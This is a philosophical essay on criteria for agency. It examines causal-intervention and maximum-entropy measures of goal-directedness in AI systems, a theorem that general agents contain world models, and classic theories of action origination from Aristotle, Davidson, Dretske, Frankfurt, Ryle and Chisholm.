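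Kenton and colleagues require a system to adapt when its surroundings change and to stop adapting when its behaviour no longer affects the outcome. A rock meets the first requirement, since it takes a different path down a different slope, but it would go on following the slope even if somebody had arranged to carry it to the bottom anyway. The mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice if it got the cheese whichever way it went. The same kind of experiment separates ends from means. The mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so it cared about its position only as a means.

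On this definition, a finished thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the system including its training is an agent, but the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, generally is not.

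These verdicts are consistent, but some are hard to accept. The game-playing program that no longer learns would presumably not be an agent, and neither would a bacterium. If its flagella began to push it the wrong way, an individual bacterium would probably keep swimming away from its food, though its descendants might evolve a correction. By analogy with the thermostat, the agent would be the bacterium together with its evolutionary history, even though the bacterium alone does the swimming. Including the creation process can also make the test too easy to pass. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, a wider pipe would have led to a bigger rock, so the rock and the choosing together pass the test. The obvious explanation is that only the plumber is an agent.

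It is also unclear when a policy has changed. Suppose a program with frozen parameters reads a notice that its controls are reversed, and steers accordingly. The notice changed the program's policy if a policy is a rule for choosing the next move based on position, but not if it is a rule for choosing the next move based on everything the program has read. The same difficulty arises with humans, whom Kenton and colleagues count as agents because they adapt when "suitably informed". In their online summary of *Discovering Agents*, they accept that whether something is a decision depends on the modeller's choice of variables.

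### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point to a related problem. Kenton and colleagues' method requires the modeller to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", and it can find an agent in a model with these labels but none in essentially the same model without them. MacDermott and colleagues drop the labels, return to Dennett's idea of predictive usefulness, and score goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

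To calculate the score, they first choose a valuation function u and ask what behaviour it predicts. They don't assume that the system is good at pursuing u. Instead, for each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves exactly that level, because it assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

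π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[u | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[u | d′, s]),

where d is an option, s is what the system observes, and β is a number for how strongly the policy favours better options. If β is 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it approaches perfect maximisation. The score of a system with policy π, called its maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG_u(π) = max_β E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k) ],

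where k is the number of options. It is the average amount by which the best of these policies predicts the system's choices better than a uniform random guess, measured in logarithms of probability. With several decisions, one adds up the gains.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Setting β to ln 2 gives the best prediction, with a probability of 0.8 that the mouse goes to the cheese's side. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that ignores it scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and consistent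 avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent pursuit.

The measure correctly gives a score of 0 to the valuation function that assigns zero to everything, because that function yields only a random guess. Functions that copy a system's policy are more of a problem. MacDermott and colleagues exclude them by valuing only outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, and not the system's own actions. They acknowledge that if actions count as outcomes, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score.

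But leaving out the actions doesn't exclude the thermostat with welded contacts, which still gets the maximum score if the modeller values heat. The rolling rock does too, if the modeller treats each direction as an option and prefers lower ground. This is because the measure compares the goal with random choice, whereas Dennett compared it with what we could already predict from a physical or design description. His lectern would also score very highly against a lectern that moved at random.

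MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without falling off the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In one experiment they made the system choose more of its moves at random, which should lower a measure of goal pursuit. As the proportion of random moves rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the system's score for the goal they had set fell from 2.4 to nearly 0. They also had a program search for the valuation of the squares that best predicted the system's behaviour, and the score for that fell from 26.1 to about 0.09.

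In the other experiment the system always behaved optimally, but the target grew from one square to four. The system's score for the goal the experimenters had set was 37.8 with one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall by saying that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, but they don't explain the small rise at the end. The score for the best-fitting valuation stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. This is because the system always headed for the nearest part of the target, so its behaviour best fitted a narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

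### Is goal pursuit in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no refinement will make such measures objective, partly because goals can always be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or be content to claim it and eat it later. Further experiments, such as offering the mouse bread, can settle some of this, but they will always leave finer distinctions open.

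That is true, but having one of these goals may still differ from having none. A burglar may be after the money or the thrill, and perhaps he couldn't tell us which. He is still after something, and we can be more confident of that than of exactly what it is.

Rajcic and Søgaard also construct cases in which random behaviour is as good as any other. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The measure gives a score of 0 in such cases, because a goal doesn't help predict a system's behaviour if the system can't affect whether the goal is met. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that the measure counts any behaviour as goal-directed here, since every strategy is optimal, but they concede the score of 0 in a footnote about the maze without cheese. A hungry mouse may well search an empty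 maze for cheese, so a score of 0 means that the measure has found no evidence of a goal, not that the mouse has none. MacDermott and colleagues say much the same when they describe their measure as one of evidence.

When two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This is a serious practical limitation, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

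They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept this and deny that it makes goals subjective. We choose which key to try in a lock, but whether it turns depends on the key and the lock. The charge of subjectivity is stronger when it concerns the choice of model. If a modeller treats the welded thermostat as having options and assigns value to heat, it will score as a perfect pursuer of heat, and nothing in the measure rules out that model.

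Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system avoids these choices. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as support for the view that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, but they admit that it may instead reflect the limitations of the classifiers.

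### A lookup table that matches a planner

The inside of a system matters most when its behaviour can't settle whether it is pursuing a goal or merely fits one. Two imaginary robots run errands in the same building. One has a map, works out where different routes lead and takes the best one. The other looks up each move in a gigantic table, which lists what the first robot would do after every possible history of inputs. The two robots behave identically, even in new surroundings or when somebody reverses their controls, because the table covers those histories too. Any test based only on what the robots do, or would do, must therefore give the same result for both.

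Nobody could build such a table. If the robot can receive ten different inputs at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of a hundred inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett similarly argues that adding even a few more inputs or abilities to a design tends to increase its internal complexity enormously, so a finite brain that copes with so many situations must represent them in some compact and general way. Versatile behaviour is therefore excellent evidence that a system is not using such a table.

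But it is only evidence, and Dennett doesn't think a system needs any particular mechanism to be a believer. The intentional stance only has to predict its behaviour reliably and extensively. By that standard the robot with the table qualifies. Orseau and colleagues discuss a real system that partly resembles it, a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo that can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. However, the network is far more compact than a table and doesn't store a reply for each position.

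One can object that looking up a move isn't deciding on it, and that whoever filled in the table did the deciding. This explains why the robot's moves are so sensible, and it is close to Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat. It is less helpful if a random process filled in the table and got every entry right by chance. Nobody would then have decided anything, but the robot would run its errands just as well.

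Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that may seem to rule out this possibility. Their environments have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. An agent is a policy that takes a goal and a history and returns an action. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charging station, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

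Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

when n is greater than 1. If P is ½ and the agent handles goals of 101 steps perfectly, the error is at most about 0.07. If it succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.1. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate world models, even if they often fail.

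The proof offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.7 each time a robot pushes it. The robot must push the door ten times and bet on whether it will open at most r times or more than r times. If r is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 0.65, so a good agent bets on more than six. If r is 7, the chance of more than seven is only 0.38, so it bets on at most seven. An observer who sees the robot switch at 7 can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.64 and 0.74, without watching the door. More pushes would narrow the range.

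To test the method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its world model. Even so, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This goes well beyond theorems like Savage's, which derive beliefs from orderly preferences. Such a theorem may let us assign beliefs to a system that acts at random, and those beliefs can be unrelated to its actual surroundings. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the system is competent, and from this they recover the actual probabilities.

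But their method uses only the policy, and the two robots have the same policy. If the planner is good enough to meet the theorem's conditions, the method extracts the same world model from the table as from the planner. The theorem shows that the table contains information about the building, as a tide table contains information about the moon, but not that either robot uses that information to work out what will happen. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't proved that the agent uses the model to plan. They do say that the agent must have "learned" the model, but the proof doesn't depend on where the policy came from, so it applies equally to a table filled in by chance. "World model" is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for many kinds of system and can regard even an action policy as implicitly containing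 one.

We can also learn little about simple agents from the theorem. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. The main result doesn't cover a bacterium or a thermostat either, because neither takes on a range of new goals. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't. Neither version shows that a system must have a world model to be an agent.

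We can tell the two robots apart only by looking inside them. If we move a wall on the planner's internal map, its routes change wherever that wall matters. If we change one entry in the other robot's table, only its move after one particular history changes. Richens and colleagues describe similar tests on neural networks, in which researchers alter a network's internal representation of its surroundings and check whether its behaviour changes to match. A system that passes this test is probably using its model to choose what to do. But a bacterium doesn't plan with a map either, so if it is an agent, the table robot's lack of planning isn't enough to show that it isn't one.

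## Origination of action

People who object that the robot with the table isn't deciding anything often add that whoever filled in the table did the deciding. Their objection concerns where the robot's moves come from. According to the origination criterion, an agent is the source of its actions and not merely a link in the causal chain that leads to them.

Aristotle gives the classic example in *Physics*, in which a man moves his hand, the hand moves a stick, and the stick moves a stone. Aristotle thinks that the man, unlike the stick, doesn't move other things only because something else moves him. Both move the stone, but Aristotle holds that the man moves it "more strictly", because he moves the stick and not the other way round. He could also move the stone without the stick, whereas the stick can't move it without him.

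This is a good way to tell a tool from its user, but it doesn't show that the user is an agent. Aristotle also mentions the wind, which can knock a thing over either directly or by blowing a stone at it. The wind moves the stone as the man moves the stick, yet the wind is an agent only in the broadest sense of the word. Something else probably moves the man in turn, which leads to a regress. But a source can itself have a cause, just as a spring is the source of a river even though rain feeds the spring.

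We still need to explain why the man is a source of action and the wind isn't. The difference might be where the energy comes from, which way influence runs, what kind of internal state causes the movement, or what guides the movement as it happens.

### Energy from inside

Barandiaran and colleagues describe a line of thought on which something is a source of action because it extracts the energy that powers its activity. A bacterium, for example, swims on energy from food, whereas a stone needs a push. A cell does work that would not happen spontaneously, such as pumping out ions, by coupling reactions that release energy to reactions that need it.

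A gliding bird doesn't fit this account. The wind carries it and it moves its wings only slightly, yet it is flying towards a target. Barandiaran and colleagues accept the possible reply that these movements use the bird's own energy and cause it to fly towards its target, but point out that this reply relies on a different notion of cause. The wing movements matter because they change the bird's path, however little of the energy they supply. A lorry driver is in a similar position, since the engine does nearly all the work of getting uphill.

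A wind-up tin mouse crosses the floor on energy stored in its own spring, but it isn't an agent. This can't be because a child supplied the energy, since a bird's energy also comes from outside. It can't be because the mouse didn't gather the energy itself either, since a hospital patient fed entirely through a drip can still act, for example by waving to a visitor.

### Influence that runs outwards

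An observer could record how a system and its surroundings change over time, rather than measure energy. If changes in the mechanisms that produce the system's behaviour reliably precede and help predict changes in the surroundings, the system looks like the source of the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues warn that statistical measures of this kind typically assume that the pattern of interaction is stable over time and close to linear, which may often be false.

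Their main objection is an example in which one person falls off a cliff and another dives from it into the sea. Only the dive is an action, but gravity, air resistance and wind dominate both movements for almost the whole descent. The difference lies in a split second at the edge, and a statistical measure would probably miss it without a large sample of nearly identical falls and dives.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require something weaker than causing the whole movement, which they call modulation. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment, they write

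dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each state changes in a way that depends on both. Q stands for the conditions under which agent and environment interact, such as whether there is ground underfoot. The equation for Δp introduces an asymmetry because, during some interval T, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions. The diver's leg muscles push her off the rock into the air, and gravity then pulls her down. The same push in the middle of a field would only make her hop, so the effect of a movement also depends on conditions she doesn't control.

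This account fits the bird well, because tilting a wing changes how the wind acts on it. But surroundings can also change the conditions, as when a gust blows somebody off the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that this happens only by accident, whereas an agent modulates its interactions "systematically and repeatedly". A geyser does this too, since its underground water heats up until it erupts, which empties the channel and lets cooler water in, and the cycle starts again. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude the geyser by their other two conditions, individuality and normativity, but then modulation alone doesn't explain origination.

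The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease raises a similar problem. Her muscles supply the energy, activity in her brain comes before the shaking, and the shaking may spill her tea. Barandiaran and colleagues count her as the source of the tremor and rely on their normativity condition to rule it out as an action. But they also write that an agent isn't driven to act by internal modules and instead drives itself "as a whole". By that standard she isn't the source of the tremor, because a local fault produces it. This seems closer to how people talk, since she would say that her hand is shaking, not that she is shaking it. However, a deliberate wave of the hand also starts with activity in particular parts of the brain, so we need to know why that activity counts as hers.

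### Reasons as causes

One answer is that her reasons are among the causes of the wave but not of the tremor. Davidson defended this view in a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A "primary reason" for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone who flips a switch, for example, may want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson claims that the primary reason causes the action.

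Davidson argues that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A man may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet exercise only because he likes the company. "He exercised because he wanted to lose weight" therefore means more than "he exercised and he wanted to lose weight", and Davidson argues that we cannot explain the difference unless we treat the "because" as causal. Similarly, an actress with Parkinson's disease who is playing a frightened woman may want her hand to shake, and it does shake, but not because she wants it to.

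Some philosophers had objected that causes are events, whereas beliefs and desires are states. Davidson replies that a bridge can collapse because of a structural defect, which is also a state, and that a suitable event usually accompanies the state. A driver signals when he notices his turn coming up, and noticing is an event. Others had objected that causes require laws, and that no strict laws connect reasons with actions. Davidson agrees that there are no such laws but denies that he needs them. Suppose the hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused the catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Some law may cover what happened, but it won't be about newspaper pages. The laws that cover actions may likewise be about neurology, not reasons.

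These replies are persuasive, and causal theories of this kind became standard. On these theories, a person is the source of a movement when her own attitudes cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents object that people can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention, as when someone on the telephone starts drawing circles. Davidson would say that "for no reason" means for no reason beyond wanting to do it. The main alternative is agent causation, on which the person herself, and no event in her, causes the movement.

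### Causing a movement because of what it represents

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes a worry about treating reasons as causes. When he raised his arm to turn on his computer, the arm's motion surely had a neurophysiological explanation, even if nobody yet knows how to give it. It is then unclear what his desire to write is still needed to explain.

Davidson can answer that the desire is itself a neural event under another description. But a cause can have a meaning that makes no difference to its effect. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, which would have broken whatever her words meant. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* and in later work, Dretske therefore required that an agent's internal state cause its movement because of what the state represents.

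In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske explains how this is possible by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause comes before the effect and sets it off, while a structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Electrical and chemical events trigger an animal's behaviour, but what the animal represents can be a structuring cause of it.

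Suppose a young bird eats a foul-tasting butterfly and is sick. Before this, a certain pattern of activity occurred in its visual system whenever it saw such a butterfly, but the pattern had no particular effect on what it did. The bird learns from the experience, and the pattern now makes it turn away. The pattern gained this effect because it indicates foul-tasting butterflies, so what it represents helps to explain why the bird turns away.

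On Dretske's view, plants and machines behave but do not act. *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises his account of behaviour as the production of an external effect by an internal cause, and says that evolution has fixed the structure of this process in plants, as builders have in machines. An engineer connected a thermostat's strip to the switch because the strip indicates the temperature. A plant may flower in response to an internal signal that spring has come because earlier plants with that connection left more offspring. In neither case did the internal state come to control behaviour because of what it indicated to that individual, so neither the plant nor the thermostat is acting.

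By the same reasoning, a bacterium doesn't act when it steers towards food, nor does a spider when it builds its first web, because evolution settled how they do these things. Yet Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that computer programs trained by supervised learning or reinforcement learning meet Dretske's criteria, because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answers, such as photographs with labels. Butlin denies that programs trained this way are agents. He argues that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for, and so produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on the inputs they receive next. This amendment is sensible, because a program that labels photographs doesn't use its labels to bring anything about.

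A game-playing program trained by reinforcement would remain an agent after its learning stopped, because its past learning still explains its moves. This is more plausible than Kenton and colleagues' view that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent. But relying on the past has a drawback, since an exact copy of the experienced bird that came together by chance wouldn't be acting when it avoided the same butterflies in the same way, because it had never learned anything.

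### The climber who loses his grip

In a 1973 essay, Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to escape the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of them. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that he loosens his hold. He may never have chosen to let go, and he didn't do it intentionally. Yet the desire and belief that caused the movement were the kind that would have given him a reason for it.

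Dretske's demand doesn't clearly solve the problem, since the thought unnerves the climber because of what it represents. One could reply that learning never connected this thought with this movement, but a climber who once saw a partner fall might have learned to shake at the thought of dropping someone.

Cases where the causal chain departs from the agent's plan after the movement are easier to handle. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man acted, since he fired the gun, but the death didn't come about as he planned. David Armstrong proposed that the causal chain must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning, which rules out the pig case. His proposal doesn't rule out the climber's case, because the climber thinks that loosening his hold will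 free him of the weight, and it does. The deviation occurs between his thoughts and the movement of his hands. Davidson argues that adding a further desire to loosen his hold won't help, since we would still have to say how that desire caused the movement. He despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

The main reply is that an intention has to control the details of a movement, not just start it. A climber who was letting go deliberately would open his left hand first, or wait for a count of three, if he had planned to. The unnerved climber's grip would fail in the same way whatever he had planned.

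This distinguishes the two climbers, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose somebody reads the climber's intention from a brain scan and uses electrodes to move the climber's fingers to match it exactly. Every detail of the movement depends on the climber's intention, yet it isn't clear that he is the one letting go. We could rule out causal chains that run through another person's choices, but then we would have to explain why that person's involvement matters, since a nerve implant doing the same job wouldn't seem to stop the climber from being the one who acts.

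"Control" also needs explaining without assuming an agent who does the controlling. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as the most serious and persistent problem for the standard theory. It reports that Alvin Goldman thought describing the right kind of causation was an empirical task, not a philosophical one. Neuroscientists may well discover what happens in the brain when someone lets go on purpose, but they first have to know which cases of letting go are on purpose.

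### Guidance while the movement happens

In his 1978 essay "The Problem of Action", reprinted in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), Harry Frankfurt argues that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening. He grants that actions are as likely to have causes as other events are, but denies that having a particular kind of causal history is part of what makes them actions.

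Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when adjustments to its course compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. An action is a purposive movement that the agent guides. Carter gives Frankfurt's example of a pupil that dilates as the light fades, which is purposive but not an action because the person isn't guiding it.

Frankfurt also argues that guidance can't depend on distinctively human abilities. A spider that walks along the ground is doing something, while a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings is not. He thinks this is the same contrast as between a person who raises an arm and one whose arm somebody lifts. If so, we can't explain the contrast with concepts that don't apply to spiders, such as reasons or intentions. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* raise the possibility that spiders do have intentions. That would weaken the example, but Frankfurt could make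 the same argument with a worm.

A defender of the causal theory may suspect that guiding a movement is just one way of causing it. Frankfurt replies with the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and may never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car because he is prepared to intervene if necessary. The same readiness explains why a bird that stops flapping for a few seconds is still flying and not just falling slowly. A causal account of guidance therefore has to include what the driver would do, as well as what he does.

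However, being prepared to intervene isn't enough to make an action one's own. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is prepared to intervene throughout the lesson, but the learner is driving. If we say that both of them guide the car, we can no longer use guidance to determine whose action the driving is.

Frankfurt's definition also contains the word "agent". Adjustments in the pupil come from a mechanism inside the person, as do the adjustments she makes when she threads a needle. The definition doesn't explain why only the second kind counts as guidance by the agent. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler uses psychological research to try to work out what guidance by the individual involves. If he succeeds, we could use the idea of guidance without already knowing which movements are actions.

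### Agency as internal control

More recently, Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* explains agency by where control is located. They think a goal-directed thing is usually a small entity moving within a larger "field" that directs it. A dung beetle, for example, rolls its ball away from the dung pile by following polarised light in the sky, and it gets lost if experimenters cover its view of the sky. On their account, a system is an agent to the extent that it contains both the field and what the field directs.

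Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current is carrying one of them out, even though she is swimming against it. The other is swimming out to escape noisy children. Her wish for peace and quiet, which Babcock and McShea suggest may be a large-scale pattern of neural activity, directs smaller motor centres, and these direct her muscles. Both swimmers are moving in a goal-directed way, but only the second is the agent of her movement.

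Babcock and McShea use Dennett's definition of control, on which A controls B if and only if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Control in this sense is more than determining what happens. If the world is deterministic, someone who throws dice may determine how they land but doesn't control it. More layers of internal control and more systems working side by side generally mean more agency. A rock has almost none, a bacterium has some, a beetle has more, and a person has much more. A hurricane also has some, because its rotation directs the eye and eye wall within it.

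This account correctly distinguishes the swimmers, but it has strange consequences. If external fields reduce agency, a bacterium that wanders where there is no food gradient has more agency than one following a gradient to food, and the lost beetle has more than the one that can see the sky. Babcock and McShea welcome this, and say that organisms do best by giving up some of their agency to their surroundings. But their account, like the independence measures, mistakes using information about the world for being controlled by it. The swimmer who hears the children is responding to them, but she is no less the source of what she does.

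The tremor is also a problem for their definition. Rhythmic activity in the patient's brain reliably affects smaller groups of nerves and muscles, all inside her body, so by that definition she seems to have quite a lot of control over the shaking. To exclude the tremor, they would need to distinguish the internal patterns that count as her controlling herself from those that count as something happening in her.

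### Is the thermostat a source?

If a source has to supply the energy, a battery-powered thermostat is the source of its switch's click but not of the heat. If influence has to run from the system to its surroundings, the answer depends on which part of the cycle we look at, because the room cools before the switch closes and warms up afterwards. If a source has to modulate its interaction with its surroundings, the thermostat is one, because it systematically and repeatedly turns the heating on and off. Barandiaran and colleagues' other conditions still exclude it as an agent.

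On Davidson's view, a thermostat isn't a source of action unless we follow McCarthy and credit it with beliefs. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* uses a thermostat to illustrate how beliefs and desires fit together. The thermostat closes the switch because it "wants" a warmer room and "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it. The quotation marks are appropriate because no part of the thermostat corresponds to that belief. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, nothing in the thermostat could change to reflect the replacement.

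Dretske excludes an ordinary thermostat because an engineer connected its metal strip to the switch. But some thermostats learn when a household gets up and turn the heating on beforehand. These might qualify as agents, because their own history helps to explain what they do. Butlin's amendment would probably exclude a thermostat that only copies when people turned the dial, and admit one that learns from how its heating affects the room. Babcock and McShea could allow even the ordinary thermostat some agency because its strip controls the switch, but only a little because the room's temperature controls the strip.

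Frankfurt's account is the hardest to apply to the thermostat. If someone opens a window, the thermostat compensates, so its behaviour is purposive. When a person's pupil dilates, we can say that the mechanism in the eye makes the adjustment and the person doesn't, because the person is much more than that mechanism. We can't draw the same distinction for the thermostat, because it is nothing more than its mechanism. We could conclude either that the thermostat guides its own behaviour or that it contains no agent to guide it.

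## The regress problem for causal accounts of action

Suppose someone did find a part of the thermostat that guided the rest. We could then ask why the guiding counts as something that part did, and look for a smaller part that guided it. Explanations of human action have the same problem. If we explain an action by something earlier inside the person, that thing seems to need the same kind of explanation, and so does whatever explains it. Philosophers call such a series a regress.

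Three regresses threaten the idea that agents originate their actions. The first concerns acts of will, the second concerns the causes of whatever happens inside a system, and the third concerns the agent's own causing. They are worth separating because a good reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

### Acts of will

An old theory holds that a movement is voluntary if an act of will, or volition, sets the muscles going. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) contains the best-known attack on it, which we can set out like this:

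1. Something is an action only if an act of will causes it.
2. Every act of will is itself an action.
3. No act of will causes itself, either directly or by way of others.
4. So every action has an endless series of acts of will behind it.

Nobody gets through an endless series of acts before pulling a trigger, so either nobody ever acts or one of the premises is false.

Ryle argued that if a man can't help willing to pull the trigger, it is absurd to call his pulling it voluntary. But if his willing is voluntary, the theory requires an earlier act of will to make it so, another before that, and so on.

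Defenders of the theory might limit premise 1 to bodily movements, which would end the series after one step. Ryle thinks they can't consistently do this. They introduced acts of will to explain why people deserve praise or blame, and people can also deserve praise for concentrating on algebra or blame for what they imagine. So on their theory some mental operations need acts of will too, and it is hard to see why acts of will should be exempt.

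Some modern philosophers exempt acts of will from the regress, holding that they are actions by their own nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the regress objection begs the question against this view, but adds that the view takes as basic what seems to need explaining. This is a serious fault in a criterion for agenthood, because knowing that actions begin with acts of will, and that acts of will are themselves actions, doesn't help anyone decide whether a bacterium acts.

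Replacing acts of will with choices doesn't help. Ryle points out that most voluntary actions don't follow any indecision, so they involve no choice. Choosing is also something people do, so a voluntary choice would need a prior choice to choose.

The philosopher Arthur Danto's notion of a basic action offers a simpler way to deny premise 1. A basic action is one that we perform without doing something else to bring it about. A woman moves a stone by moving her hand, but she doesn't normally do anything else to move her hand, so the series of acts ends with that movement.

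Davidson grants that a person may cause her hand to move by contracting her muscles, and perhaps by making something happen in her brain. But he denies that this is a separate action that causes her to move her hand, because doing something that causes her hand to move *is* moving her hand.

Ryle reaches a similar conclusion. We can explain a shot by the explosion of the cartridge, the explosion by the detonator, and so on back through springs and levers to the finger squeezing the trigger. Ryle argues that we may as well stop there and say simply that the person squeezed it, because if we traced the squeezing to an earlier act of the mind, we would have to say simply that the person did that act.

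These replies stop the regress but don't explain what makes a basic action an action. No earlier act produces the movement when a woman's hand twitches or when she moves it, yet only moving it is something she does.

Davidson's own theory does offer an explanation, and it avoids the regress by denying premise 2. He keeps the idea that an action has a mental cause, but the cause is a desire together with a belief, and coming to have these isn't usually something a person does. In one of his examples, a man saws a piano in half because he wants to throw it out of the window and thinks it will go through more easily in two pieces. Wanting to throw it out isn't an action he performed, so we needn't look for an earlier act that produced the desire.

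### Earlier causes

The man's desire to be rid of the piano presumably had a cause as well, such as years of compulsory lessons. His parents may have insisted on the lessons for reasons that go back to their own childhoods. This suggests another argument:

1. Every event inside a system has an earlier event as a sufficient cause.
2. If we trace these causes back far enough, they lie outside the system, in its surroundings, its upbringing or the work of its designer.
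3. A system is the source of a movement only if the causes of the movement go back no further than the system, since any other stopping place would be arbitrary.
4. So no system is the source of any of its movements.

The series doesn't have to be endless to cause trouble. For a woman born in 1990, it only has to reach 1989.

In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) argues that an action isn't up to a person merely because its causes are inside him. Suppose one man shoots another. If somebody else forced his finger onto the trigger, or hypnotised him, the shooting wasn't up to him. Chisholm thinks the same is true if the man's own beliefs and desires caused the shot, unless he was responsible for having them. Just as a badly built dam has to break in a flood, a weak-willed man may have no alternative but to give in to a strong desire.

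Chisholm cites in support the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who discussed an ancient author's remark that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid said that this remark, taken literally, praises Cato's constitution, "which was no more the work of Cato than his existence".

Chisholm responds by denying premise 1. If the shot had no cause, nobody would be responsible for it, so he concludes that the man himself, rather than another event, causes at least one event in the action. He calls this immanent causation, and calls the ordinary kind, in which one event causes another, transeunt causation.

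Chisholm applies the distinction to Aristotle's example of a man who moves a stone with a stick. The stick's motion causes the stone's, the hand's motion causes the stick's, and we can trace the causes back through the muscles to the brain. But the man himself causes some event, presumably in the brain, that no other event causes. Each of us, when we act, is therefore "a prime mover unmoved". Chisholm acknowledges that some would attribute this prerogative only to God.

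It may seem odd that the man acts on his brain, since he may not know that he has one. Chisholm replies by distinguishing what people do from what they make happen. Anyone who picks up a stick also moves some air and takes the weight off a few blades of grass, usually without noticing. The brain event is another thing the man makes happen in picking up the stick. It differs from the movement of the air only in being a cause of the stick's movement rather than an effect of it.

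This deals with the oddity, but Chisholm's view seems to have the awkward consequence that much of what people do isn't really their doing. He accepts that our desires necessitate what we do, perhaps more often than not, yet he says we are mistaken to call the shot the man's act if the man's beliefs and desires caused it. A starving woman who can't help eating a sandwich may not deserve blame for taking it, but she is still eating it, which is different from having someone push it into her mouth.

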